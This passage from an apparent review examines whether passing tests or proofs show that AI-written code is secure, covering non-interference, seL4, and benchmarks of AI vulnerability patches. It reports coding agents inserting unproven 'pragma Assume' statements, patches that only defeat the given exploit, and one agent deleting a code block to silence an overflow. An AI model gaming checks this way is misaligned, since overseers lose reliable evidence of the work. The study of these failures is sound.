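A theorem about single runs can establish non-interference if it determines the public result without mentioning the secret. One of the six SWE-bench specifications happens to do this. A function in Astropy, a library for astronomers, checks whether a file is in the FITS image format. When it receives a file path, its result should depend only on the file's extension, but the old code sometimes also used another argument. The specification requires the result to match the extension check whatever the other argument is. Two calls with the same path must therefore return the same result, which is what non-interference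 would require if the other argument were secret.

Without such a specification, the theorem has to be about two runs. Anthropic and Theorem's method could handle this, because its theorems cover failed assertions. If the self-composed function `pages_twice` were an entry point, proving that its assertion never fails would prove that the page count reveals nothing about the salary. The actual function would fail this check. Somebody would also have to write such entry points for each library and decide what is secret.

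AI systems have already proved secrecy theorems about real software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes work on libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean about libsignal's machine code. The theorems cover authentication and several kinds of secrecy, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.

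Cryptographers usually define confidentiality by comparison. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, and must not be able to identify which it was with probability much better than one half. A theorem of this form is about how runs with different secrets relate. Another approach, symbolic analysis, treats encryption as unbreakable and often checks only that the attacker can't work out the secret in any run, which is a trace property. Two theorems about "secrecy" can therefore establish different properties.

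EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the Signal project used both computational and symbolic proofs. The proofs cover a small command-line program linked with libsignal, which sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They leave out key generation and rely on assumptions about the underlying cryptography.

### Reasoning about two runs in step

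There are several ways to prove a theorem that compares runs. Self-composition turns it into an ordinary theorem about one larger program. Relational logic, which Nick Benton introduced in 2004, keeps the two runs separate and reasons about them together. Its basic statement has the form

{Φ} c₁ ~ c₂ {Ψ}

This means that if c₁ and c₂ start in states related by Φ and both finish, their final states are related by Ψ. For the payroll function, c₁ and c₂ are both `pages`, Φ is staff₁ = staff₂, and Ψ is n₁ = n₂.

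The proof goes through the code line by line. After `n = staff // 20`, the two values of n are equal because both runs divided the same number by 20. The next line adds a page if the top salary has six digits. The salaries may differ between the runs, so only one run may add a page. In that case n₁ and n₂ differ by 1, and the proof fails.

Suppose the developers reserve the extra page in every report, so that the function returns `staff // 20 + 1`. The proof now takes one step, since both runs apply the same calculation to the same number, and it doesn't require anyone to specify how long the report should be.

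Keeping the runs in step makes proofs about loops easier. Suppose a program adds up a list of public invoices and also updates a secret log. If the two copies run one after the other, the prover has to describe the exact total from the first loop before comparing it with the total from the second. If they run in step, the prover only needs to show that both loops are at the same invoice with the same total so far, and that each round preserves this. The method is harder to apply if the secret determines how many rounds a loop takes, because the two copies can then take different numbers of rounds.

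Cryptographers use a version of this logic with probabilities, in tools such as EasyCrypt, to prove theorems about attackers who guess.

### Type systems that track secrets

In 1996 Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine showed how a compiler could enforce non-interference with a simple check. The programmer labels each variable as public or secret, and the checker enforces two restrictions:

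- The program must not assign a value calculated from a secret variable to a public one.
- Inside a branch or loop whose condition depends on a secret, the program must not change any public variable.

They proved that every program that obeys these restrictions satisfies non-interference. The proof compares runs, but researchers need to do it only once for each language. Checking a new program then means reading its code, which is fast enough to repeat after every patch. The payroll function fails the check because `n = n + 1` changes a public variable inside a condition that depends on a secret salary.

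The check rejects some safe programs. If both branches of a condition on a secret set n to 4, the result reveals nothing, but the program still breaks the restriction on branches. A PIN check fails too, since its answer depends on the PIN. Sabelfeld and Myers therefore gave type rules for their policy of permitted disclosures. The original system also ignores running time and allows a program to loop forever for some secrets and not others.

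Few widely used languages have such labels, so applying this method to an existing project usually means adding them first.

### The information-flow proof of seL4

The best-known secrecy proof for a large piece of working software is for the operating-system kernel seL4. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues proved an information-flow theorem, a variant of non-interference, about the 8,830 lines of C code that implement it. The kernel divides a computer into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which. Roughly, they proved that what happens in a partition can depend only on that partition and on those allowed to send it information.

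An operating system can run indefinitely, so the proof works one step at a time. It shows that any two states of the system that look the same to a partition still look the same to it after the kernel's next step, provided they also agree on anything that may legitimately influence the partition in that step. Repeating the argument extends the result to runs of any length.

Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract description of the kernel. An earlier proof had shown that the C code refines that description. Because refinement can break some secrecy policies, the team used a form of the policy that refinement preserves. This form forbids visible unpredictability, so they had to settle choices the abstract description had left open.

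The theorem assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the kernel's assembly code are correct. It also requires a fixed schedule for the partitions, with all device interrupts except the timer's switched off. It doesn't cover timing channels, so one partition might still learn about another from how quickly its own memory reads finish.

It also does not cover what programs do with information they are allowed to have. A payroll service running in its own partition could still reveal salaries through the length of its report, because the policy permits it to send replies.

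### Theorems that promise too little

Critics of proof-based certification point out that a proof establishes only the statement someone wrote down. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this. A model can't get a false proof past Lean unless the checker has a bug, and such bugs have been rare, so specifications are the weak point. A specification can leave out a requirement or misdescribe how the programming language works. It can also be vacuous, meaning that any program satisfies it, for example because no input meets its precondition.

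As with relational tests, a single wrong label can make a secrecy theorem worthless. If someone marks the top salary as public, the theorem holds even for the leaky payroll function. The same happens if the list of permitted disclosures includes the whole secret.

AI agents can also weaken a proof by adding unproven assumptions. In SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification, the statement `pragma Assume` makes the prover accept a condition without evidence. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used coding agents to write verified security software in SPARK. Vaughan (2026) reports that the agents' instructions had to ban `pragma Assume` and treat any use of it as a defect that blocks the code.

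One defence is to check that a specification can fail. Amrollahi and colleagues tested each of their specifications on both the faulty and the corrected code. The Signal team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each broke one of the symbolic security theorems. A vacuous theorem would not pass this check, because no bug can break it. But the check covers only the bugs somebody tried, as do SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests.

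Ordinary tests can also help. In a side project described by OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The proof couldn't show that the account matches the standard interpreter, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

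People who favour proof reply that a specification is much shorter than a proof, and that nobody has to read the proof. In the Signal project, the trusted specifications and the description of the processor came to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. They are still about three times as long as seL4's C code. Later projects can reuse the description of the processor, but someone has to review the security policies for each program.

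It also matters which code a proof covers. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy in a dispute with a developer of cryptographic software, alleges serious flaws in a library that Signal uses and, separately, bugs in code with a formal proof. This is one side's account, but a project with some proofs can easily look more thoroughly verified than it is.

### What proofs cost now

The strongest practical objection to requiring proof used to be the amount of work involved. The original verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose proof of correctness is eight times as long as the compiler.

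The recent projects have changed this a great deal. The Signal proofs took four weeks, and the proofs for 123 libraries took a few weeks. A patch may invalidate parts of an existing proof, and AI can also help repair them. In the Move project, Claude did much of this repair.

Writing specifications still takes human effort, but Amrollahi and colleagues argue that researchers need to write each benchmark specification only once and can reuse it for every later model. They think researchers could already write a hundred for SWE-bench by hand, but they call programs with many files, changing state or parallel tasks an open problem. About half of SWE-bench's tasks involve mathematical Python libraries, where Lean has the most existing material to build on. Those tasks are convenient to start with, but mathematical functions seldom handle secrets. To write a security specification for a web service,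 someone first has to decide who may learn which information.

### Compilers and processors

A proof about source code may not hold for the program that runs. CompCert addresses part of this problem with a proof that the compiled program's visible behaviour, such as its input and output, is behaviour the source program allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale verification.

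Running time isn't part of that behaviour, so a compiler could satisfy such a theorem and still introduce a timing leak. It could also delete a line that wipes a key from memory, because nothing reads that memory afterwards. Researchers in secure compilation are trying to extend compiler proofs to cover such security properties. In 2020, for example, Gilles Barthe and colleagues presented a modified CompCert with a proof that it preserves constant-time behaviour.

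The alternative is to prove theorems about the compiled program directly, as the Anthropic and Signal projects did. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that this leaves less to trust, because a bug in the compiler can no longer undermine the proof. But the proof applies to only one compiled program. Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V and musl, a small implementation of the C standard library. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM with glibc, a larger implementation.

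The C library and processor affect how hard the proof is. The function that compares two strings has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, while the version glibc uses on the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316, with 45 jumps. The security firms Zellic and V12 started on this problem in mid-September, and by the end of October they had a proof that covers complete runs of one x86 program with glibc. The proof assumes a specific processor and that Linux never refuses certain memory requests.

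Even a proof about machine code covers only the effects included in its model of the processor, and a model that counts instructions and memory accesses can still miss leaks. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit the way processors guess the outcome of a branch and start executing code based on that guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the cache may still show which memory it read. Programs with constant-time proofs could leak this way because the models used in those proofs left out execution after a wrong guess. After the channel was discovered, researchers built models that include it.

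People who favour proof reply that tests depend on similar assumptions, which usually go unstated. A theorem's assumptions are written down, so users can compare them with their own system. Someone who relies on seL4 to separate two customers' data can see that the proof leaves out timing, and can add measures such as clearing the caches whenever the processor switches between partitions.

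## Why patches that pass their tests can still be insecure

The four views differ first on why an insecure patch can pass its tests. The tests may have no oracle for the weakness, so a test can pass even if the fault occurs while it runs. Or they may have a suitable oracle but no input that triggers the fault. The argument from hyperproperties concerns a third kind of failure, in which every run looks acceptable and the fault appears only when comparing runs.

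If one more input, or one more check on a single run, would have exposed the fault, the test suite's failure to catch it is not evidence about hyperproperties.

### How much a single exploit input misses

The most detailed evidence concerns AI agents that repair memory errors in C and C++ programs. An agent typically receives the project's code, a crash report and a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input that causes the crash. The simplest way to grade its patch is to run the PoC again and check that the program no longer crashes.

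Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many bad patches get past this check in *PatchBench*. They ran 11 agents on 213 tasks from 32 projects. They chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions that were active when the program crashed, so an agent can't find the fault just by reading the crash report. They also moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, because models may remember published fixes. For three agents, between 22% and 28% of patches closely matched the developers' own on SEC-bench, an older benchmark, compared with at most 1.4% on PatchBench.

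Each patch then faces two further checks. In the first, fuzzers search for related inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not a version with a reference patch that the researchers had checked by hand. The patched program must not crash on any of these inputs. One fuzzer, which starts from the path the PoC takes through the program, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability. The second check covers behaviour. On harmless inputs, the patched program must not cause new memory errors and must produce the same output as the reference version. It must also pass every project test that the reference version passes.

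| Agent | Original PoC no longer crashes | No crash on any related input | Also keeps the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 (97.2%) | 174 (81.7%) | 126 (59.2%) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 209 (98.1%) | 173 (81.2%) | 124 (58.2%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 (97.7%) | 161 (75.6%) | 121 (56.8%) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 205 (96.2%) | 149 (70.0%) | 90 (42.3%) |
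| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 (77.9%) | 130 (61.0%) | 94 (44.1%) |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The PoC check is also a poor way to rank the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stops the original crash far more often than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solves slightly fewer tasks.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 207 tasks, but in 33 of them a related input still crashed the patched program. The proof-of-concept (PoC) check and the check with related inputs both used a sanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory accesses while the program runs. They differed only in the number of inputs, so the PoC check missed these 33 faults because it used too few. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the line where it overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into other arrays.

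Another 48 of the 207 patches prevented a crash on every crashing input but failed the behaviour check. The PoC check lacked an oracle for these failures because it did not examine the program's output.

When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's share of solved tasks rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. But PatchBench's tasks are harder than average by design. In all of them, the developers' fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, compared with 92 of 300 tasks in SEC-bench. PatchBench's failure rates therefore probably overstate how often agents fail on memory errors in general.

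### A guard in the wrong half of the program

CVE-2022-1276, one of Shen and colleagues' examples, shows how a patch can stop a crash and leave the fault in place. It is a vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. A compiler translates the Ruby program into simpler instructions, which a virtual machine executes. The compiler and virtual machine must agree on how a method call passes its arguments. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. Otherwise, it packs them all into an array that takes up a single slot.

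An assignment to part of a string is also a method call, and the assigned value counts as an argument. If the call also has a keyword argument, it and the assigned value take up two places, so 13 ordinary arguments are enough to reach 15. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13, but a mistake in one condition made it check for 14.

With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler did not pack the 15 total arguments into an array. Because there were 15, the virtual machine processed them as if they were in an array. It used the first argument as the array's location and read memory it should not have accessed.

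The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument really is an array. That stops the reported crash, but the compiler still produces the wrong instructions:

| Call with 13 ordinary arguments, a keyword argument and an assigned value | Result with the agent's patch | What a tester needs to notice the fault |
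|---|---|---|
| Assignment to part of a string, first argument not an array | No crash | This is the reported case, and it passes |
| Assignment to part of an array | Invalid memory read | This input and the same sanitizer |
| Assignment to part of a string, first argument an array | The method silently uses the wrong arguments | This input and a check on the result |

In the last case, the first argument passes the new check because it is an array, so the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list. Nothing crashes, and only someone who knows what the assignment should have done would notice the wrong result. Both faults are still visible in a single run.

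The agent's choice was typical. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function named in the crash report. In the 92 tasks where the developers had made their fix elsewhere, 64% of the patches still changed a function named in the report.

### Patches that change what the program does

A patch that fails PatchBench's behaviour check may be secure but broken. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, the agent Buttercup removed an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. The share of solved tasks therefore does not measure security.

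Wrong output can also be a sign that the vulnerability remains. Of Codex's 48 patches that failed on behaviour, 18 failed only the output comparison. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 by hand and judged that none had fixed the vulnerability. Even among the Codex patches that passed every check, about 7% left the underlying cause partly unfixed.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found a similar gap with a different method. They collected 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each patch, they built the program, ran the PoC ten times, and then ran the project's existing tests, followed by the tests the developers had added with their own fix. Repeating the PoC helps catch intermittent faults, but each run is still judged separately.

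| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests | Share of PoC-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests hardly distinguish good patches from bad ones. Nearly every patch passes them, including most of those that fail the new tests.

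PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, shows what the new tests add. The function could treat two arguments of different types as if both were strings, try to read one of them as text, and crash. The developers corrected the rule that sorts arguments by type. A more defensive patch would check the arguments just before the function reads them as text and raise an error unless both are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's earlier tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` and treat the string as a number. The developers' patch returns the right list, while the defensive one rejects the call. The developers' new test makes this call and compares the result with the expected list.

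The defensive patch is wrong, but nothing suggests it is insecure. For Claude Opus 4.7, 32.7% of crash-stopping patches depart from what the developers wanted, but some of those may be secure. A developer's test can also be too narrow, like the Keras test described earlier that required particular words in an error message. Le and colleagues accept that upstream tests are an imperfect measure of whether a patch is acceptable.

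Another of their experiments suggests why the gap exists. For the 62 Go bugs, they compared agents that had only a description of the bug with agents that could also read the exploit's source code. The agents that could read the exploit wrote 16 more patches that stopped it, but only four more that passed the developers' new tests. They mostly used the extra information to defeat that particular exploit.

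### Comparing two programs and comparing two runs

PatchBench runs the patched program and the reference version on the same input and compares their outputs. This can look like the comparison that hyperproperties call for, but it relates two programs, whereas non-interference relates two runs of one program. Let Q be the patched program and R the reference version, and let out(Q, p, s) be the public output of Q on public input p and secret s. The two requirements are then:

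- Agreement with the reference: for all p and s, out(Q, p, s) = out(R, p, s).
- Non-interference: for all p, s and s′, out(Q, p, s) = out(Q, p, s′).

If R is deterministic, its output for each input is the expected answer. A tester can check each run of Q separately against that answer, so agreement with R is a trace property of Q.

A patched program can therefore agree with its reference on every input and still leak. If both programs return the payroll report's true page count, they agree for every salary, but both reveal whether the top salary has six digits. The early-exit and full-compare PIN checkers always give the same answer, so a test that compares one's answers against the other's would miss the early-exit checker's timing leak.

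The comparison can catch some leaks, though. If R satisfies non-interference and Q always agrees with R, then Q satisfies it too:

out(Q, p, s) = out(R, p, s) = out(R, p, s′) = out(Q, p, s′)

Suppose the reference version of the payroll function always reserves the extra page, and a model's patch adds it only for six-digit salaries. With 60 staff and a top salary of 90,000, the reference returns 4 and the patch returns 3. Comparing one run of each program exposes the leak without testing a second salary. This comparison works only if the reference doesn't have the same leak and the test records the channel the leak uses. PatchBench records results such as decoded values, generated files and return values, so it would not detect a difference in running time.

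Shen and colleagues do compare runs of a single program at one point, to remove noise from the oracle. They run the reference version three times on each harmless input and drop the input if the output varies. No secret changes between these runs.

Outside a benchmark, there is no reference patch to compare a new patch with, so *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares the patched program with the original vulnerable one. It runs both programs on inputs that don't crash the original and compares the values that the affected function writes to its variables. In one example, from the smart-card software OpenSC, the original program converts a name to a number and uses it as an array index without checking the upper limit. An incorrect patch rejects every name that converts successfully. The crash disappears and the project's tests pass, but the program can no longer create the files it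 is meant to create, and running both versions on a single valid name is enough to show the difference.

Sarker and Lahiri tried this on 251 incorrect patches that stopped the original crash and 134 correct ones. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and looking only for new crashes or build failures caught 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing the two programs caught 10% when the inputs came from altering bytes of the PoC, and 64% when a language model analyzed each patch and suggested inputs likely to reveal a change. A better oracle helped little without suitable inputs. The researchers made the incorrect patches by altering developers' fixes, for example by reversing a condition, so these figures don't show how often AI-written patches are wrong.

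The method also flagged 18% of the correct patches, because developers sometimes change harmless behaviour on purpose. This problem is worse for patches that fix leaks. The leaky payroll function never crashes, so the method classes all of its inputs as harmless, which means that none of its outputs should change. Any patch that removes the leak must change the page count for some salary, and the method would flag that change as a possible fault.

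### Patches for ordinary bugs

Most of AI agents' patches are not meant to fix vulnerabilities, but they can still introduce them. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, had Llama 3.3 write patches for more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues. They scanned the changed files with three static-analysis tools and counted a new vulnerability if at least two tools flagged it. They counted 185 in Llama's patches and 20 in the developers'.

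The most common vulnerabilities in the model's patches were command injection (97 instances), running external text as code (54), unsafe deserialization (21), path traversal (19) and weak cryptography (12). A test could expose the first four by supplying a hostile input and checking for its effect, but SWE-bench's tests rarely do either.

This result doesn't give the share of passing patches that are insecure, because the patches were not limited to those that passed their tests. Agreement between two tools also doesn't confirm a vulnerability. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, described earlier, covers the same model and dataset, so its count and this one are not independent evidence.

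Sajadi and colleagues also examined published patches from three agents for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set. OpenHands had 195 flagged files, against three for AutoCodeRover and two for HoneyComb. But 47 of the 195 were tests or scripts for reproducing the bug, and the other 148 came from just 15 issues. Most of OpenHands's total came from a few runaway runs, the most extreme of which produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines.

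One of OpenHands's more ordinary patches concerned a Django feature that checks whether a database record would break a rule. The developers' fix removed an unwanted sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer and assembled the query as text. It passed the values safely but pasted in the column names, so an attacker who controls a column name could change the query. Two tools flagged this as SQL injection.

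In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) used a simple agent with four models and screened only the patches that had resolved their SWE-bench issue and passed the project's full test suite. They found weaknesses in 6.0% of these patches from Qwen3-Coder, 5.0% from Kimi-K2-Instruct, 4.5% from GPT-5 mini and 4.3% from Claude Sonnet 4. They also show that outsiders can make agents more often produce insecure patches that pass the tests.

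These percentages are more direct evidence on the question than Sajadi and colleagues' counts, and they are much lower than the failure rates on PatchBench. Most ordinary bugs have nothing to do with security, so many patches have little opportunity to introduce a vulnerability, whereas each PatchBench task starts with a vulnerability that the agent has to remove. On Last Secure Code Benchmark, where every task involves a known vulnerability, about three quarters of working solutions were insecure. The share of passing code that is insecure depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose.

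### Silent failures and static analysis

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, September 2026) shows that static analysis can flag code that has no confirmed vulnerability. The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running the older model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results. Some tasks were to write a secure version of insecure code, and others were to fix a real vulnerability.

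Bai and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for code that passes the available functional checks but is still insecure. They searched for such code using the static-analysis tool Bandit and a score for risky combinations, such as user input that reaches a command interpreter. These methods flagged 252 results that had passed the functional checks. Manual review confirmed 170 and rejected 82, about a third. The reviewers read the code but did not run attacks. In 39 of the 170 confirmed cases, they found a partial defence that an attacker could plausibly get around.

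They sorted the 170 by what the agent had done:

- In 82 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, most often by keeping a dangerous function call from the original code.
- In 52, it added a weakness that had not been there before, such as a password written into the code.
- In 36, it added a protection that was too weak.

In one command-injection task, the agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but it kept the call that passes the input to a command interpreter. The tests supplied only harmless inputs, and the outputs were correct.

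Bai and colleagues argue that better test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate silent failures, because functional tests don't assess security. They are right if better coverage means more harmless inputs. But in this task, a single test run would expose the fault if a short input contained a second command and the test checked whether that command ran. The existing tests had no such input or check.

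Many of the 170 cases repeat the same type of weakness on the same task. On 26 tasks, three or more systems produced the same type, accounting for 107 of the cases. The shared model may be the reason, though the systems also worked from the same task descriptions. Dividing 170 by the 1,030 results doesn't show how often passing code is insecure, because some of those results failed the functional checks.

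### When passing tests is good evidence

Tests were more reliable in *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. Each vulnerability comes with the project's ordinary functional tests and an exploit test, which fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. Six repair systems produced 119 patches that passed the exploit test. The functional tests rejected 15 of these, and two reviewers judged 98 of the remaining 104 equivalent to the developers' fixes.

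The six incorrect patches omitted conditions that the developers' fixes handle but the tests don't cover, so testing more inputs could have exposed the errors. Bui and colleagues think brittle functional tests caused part of the drop, so some of the 15 rejected patches may have been correct.

The difference from PatchBench probably has two main causes. First, Vul4Py's exploit tests come from the developers' fixes and check for a particular secure response, such as rejecting a malicious file, while PatchBench's PoC check tests only whether the program still crashes. Second, Bui and colleagues told the systems which files and lines the developers had changed, so an agent was less likely to put a guard in the wrong place. PatchBench doesn't provide these locations, and its tasks are chosen so that the crash report points elsewhere.

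If the tests describe the secure behaviour well, passing them can therefore be strong evidence that a patch fixes a known vulnerability. The benchmark is less informative about other vulnerabilities, because a patch equivalent to the developers' fix has whatever other weaknesses that fix left, including any unnoticed leak.

### How much of this evidence concerns hyperproperties

Very few of these failures can be detected only by comparing several runs. Each fault that these studies describe in detail could have been caught with another input or another check on a single run. Of the 81 Codex patches that passed PatchBench's first check and failed a later one, 33 needed more crashing inputs to expose the fault and 48 needed a check on behaviour. The faults in the mruby, PHP and OpenSC patches all show up in a single run, as do the injection faults in patches for ordinary bugs.

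A few cases involving cryptography and randomness are harder to classify. Llama 3.3's patches contained 12 instances of weak cryptography, and nine of the 170 silent failures belong to the same family. A rule such as "never use MD5 to check a password" is a trace property if the trace includes function calls. But the rule exists to limit an attacker's chance of guessing a secret, which depends on more than one run. At least two of Le and colleagues' 112 bugs, in the libraries goutils and nano-id, made random strings easier to guess than they should be. Policies about such strings concern their distribution over many runs. Even if all of these cases count as relational, they are a small part of the evidence.

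The studies' methods would also have missed most leaks that only a comparison of runs can reveal:

| Study | How it detects a fault | When it could detect a leak that depends on comparing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Memory errors, output that differs from a reference patch, project tests | If the leak changes the recorded output and the reference patch doesn't share it |
| Le and colleagues | Exploit inputs, project tests, developers' new tests | If a test compares calls, or expects a result that rules out the leak |
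| Sajadi and colleagues | Patterns that static-analysis tools recognise | If the tools have a rule for the code that causes it |
| Bai and colleagues | Patterns in the code, then manual review | If the code also contains a pattern that the first step flags |
| Bui and colleagues | Developers' exploit tests, project tests | If a test compares calls, or expects a result that rules out the leak |

A patch that introduces an early exit into a login function would cause no memory error, return the right answers and contain no call that Bandit flags as dangerous. Each of these studies would probably have counted this patch as a success, so the near-absence of relational leaks in their results is weak evidence that AI-written patches rarely contain them.

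The evidence on what caused the observed failures is stronger, and it favours the third view, that testers mostly lack attacks and suitable checks on single runs. Functional pass rates can mislead people about security, as the first view holds, but the reasons they did in these studies had almost nothing to do with hyperproperties.

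## Whether AI-written code leaks secrets in ways only compared runs reveal

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine secrecy more directly than the patch studies did. In most of them, researchers read the code, searched it for risky patterns or tested one run at a time. Very few researchers have run a model's code with different secrets and compared what an attacker would see.

### A password check that returns too soon

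The clearest recent case is a login function for Django from SusVibes, the set of Python tasks mentioned earlier. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built these tasks from features that human programmers had once written insecurely. SusVibes covers 79 weakness types, including both observable-discrepancy types (CWE-203 and CWE-208), which Last Secure Code Benchmark and CWE-bench lack.

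The task is to write `verify_password()`, which checks a password against a stored hash, a scrambled form that is deliberately slow to compute. Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners log in through another service. For these accounts, the secure version computes a hash anyway and discards it. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returns immediately. It returns the correct result, but Django also computes a hash when a username doesn't exist, so an attacker can tell from an unusually fast refusal that the account is real.

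Human developers had made the same mistake. According to the public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-39329* (OSV, 2024), it affected two release series of Django until versions 4.2.14 and 5.0.7 fixed it.

The policy here is relational, since it requires the same login request to take equally long whether or not the site has an account with that name. But the Django developers' test for it, reproduced in openSUSE's *CVE 2024 39329.patch*, checks one run at a time. In three situations where the function has nothing to verify, it checks that the function calls `make_password`, which computes a hash. Zhao and colleagues identified the agent's leak by inspecting the code, and did not report comparing response times either.

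Django's maintainers had chosen this approach years before. Paglierani's 2013 report, *Account enumeration through timing attack in password verification in django.contrib.auth*, described a related leak. A maintainer vetoed timing tests because they "always fail randomly" on busy machines, and suggested counting calls to the hash function instead.

This supports the view that single-run tests can catch most vulnerabilities, including some whose policy is relational. But someone first has to know about the leak and find a single-run rule that prevents it. Such a rule can also reject safe code, so five experts reviewed SusVibes's security tests for this problem. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the developers' own solution and that another 44% might reject some unusual secure solutions. They then revised the tests.

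### Data that reaches the wrong user

Evidence on cross-user exposure is less specific. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed vibe-coded applications it studied, meaning applications built mainly by prompting an agent, with little review of the code. The risk was concentrated in broken access control, injection and authentication failures. Broken access control includes users reading one another's records, but it also includes many other flaws, so the 91.0% figure is not a rate of cross-user exposure.

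In one SusVibes example, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code for a library that manages login sessions. The code reads a session's creation time and its maximum age but never compares them, so someone who copied another user's session cookie could still use it months later. A single request with an expired cookie would expose this fault, as a single request does for the invoice fault described earlier. Neither source measures subtler flows, such as one user's data changing the length of another user's report.

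### Cryptographic code that nobody runs

Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 cryptographic programming tasks in Python for *CIPHER*. Each task has three prompts: one with bad security advice, one with no security advice and one that asks for good practice. Seven models answered every prompt five times. GPT-4o then labelled each program's vulnerabilities from a list of 58 types and cited the lines responsible.

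The share of programs with at least one label ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all models, asking for good practice lowered the share only slightly, from 74.2% with no security advice to 71.7%.

Two of the 58 types concern timing: comparing secrets with an ordinary equality test such as `==`, and checking a signature in a way that may leak through timing, such as stopping at the first wrong byte. GPT-4o flagged these comparisons as risky, but nobody measured whether they leaked. Manolov and colleagues acknowledge that CIPHER cannot capture vulnerabilities that can only be found by running the code or measuring side channels. The labels are fairly reliable, with about 86% accuracy in a human audit of 210 programs. The most common ones concerned missing authentication and mishandled keys, not timing.

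*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) scanned the source code of encryption programs. Three models wrote 240 programs, but only 56 compiled. Nine pattern rules, none about timing, flagged 57% of those 56. The models wrote ten programs per prompt at a setting that minimises variation, so many programs may be near copies.

The most common fault was reusing a nonce, a number that must be fresh for every message. Both encryption methods combine the message m with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two messages share a key and a nonce, the stream cancels out:

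c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Either ciphertext alone looks random, but together they reveal how the messages differ. A relational test could encrypt one message twice with the same key and fail the program if the ciphertexts match. So AI-written code contains faults that comparing outputs would expose, although the scanner found these without running the code.

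*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what models know about cryptography and how well they attack it. The benchmark has 135 multiple-choice questions, 30 proofs, and 150 challenges in which a model must recover a hidden text from a flawed encryption program and its output. The best of 17 models, most of them from 2025, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly and solved 56.0% of the challenges. Human experts solved 81.2% of a subset of 100 challenges.

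One challenge encrypts a message m twice with the RSA system, using the same modulus n but different exponents. The attacker sees c₁ = m⁷¹ mod n and c₂ = m¹⁰¹ mod n. Since 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, the attacker can calculate

c₁³⁷ × c₂⁻²⁶ = m (mod n)

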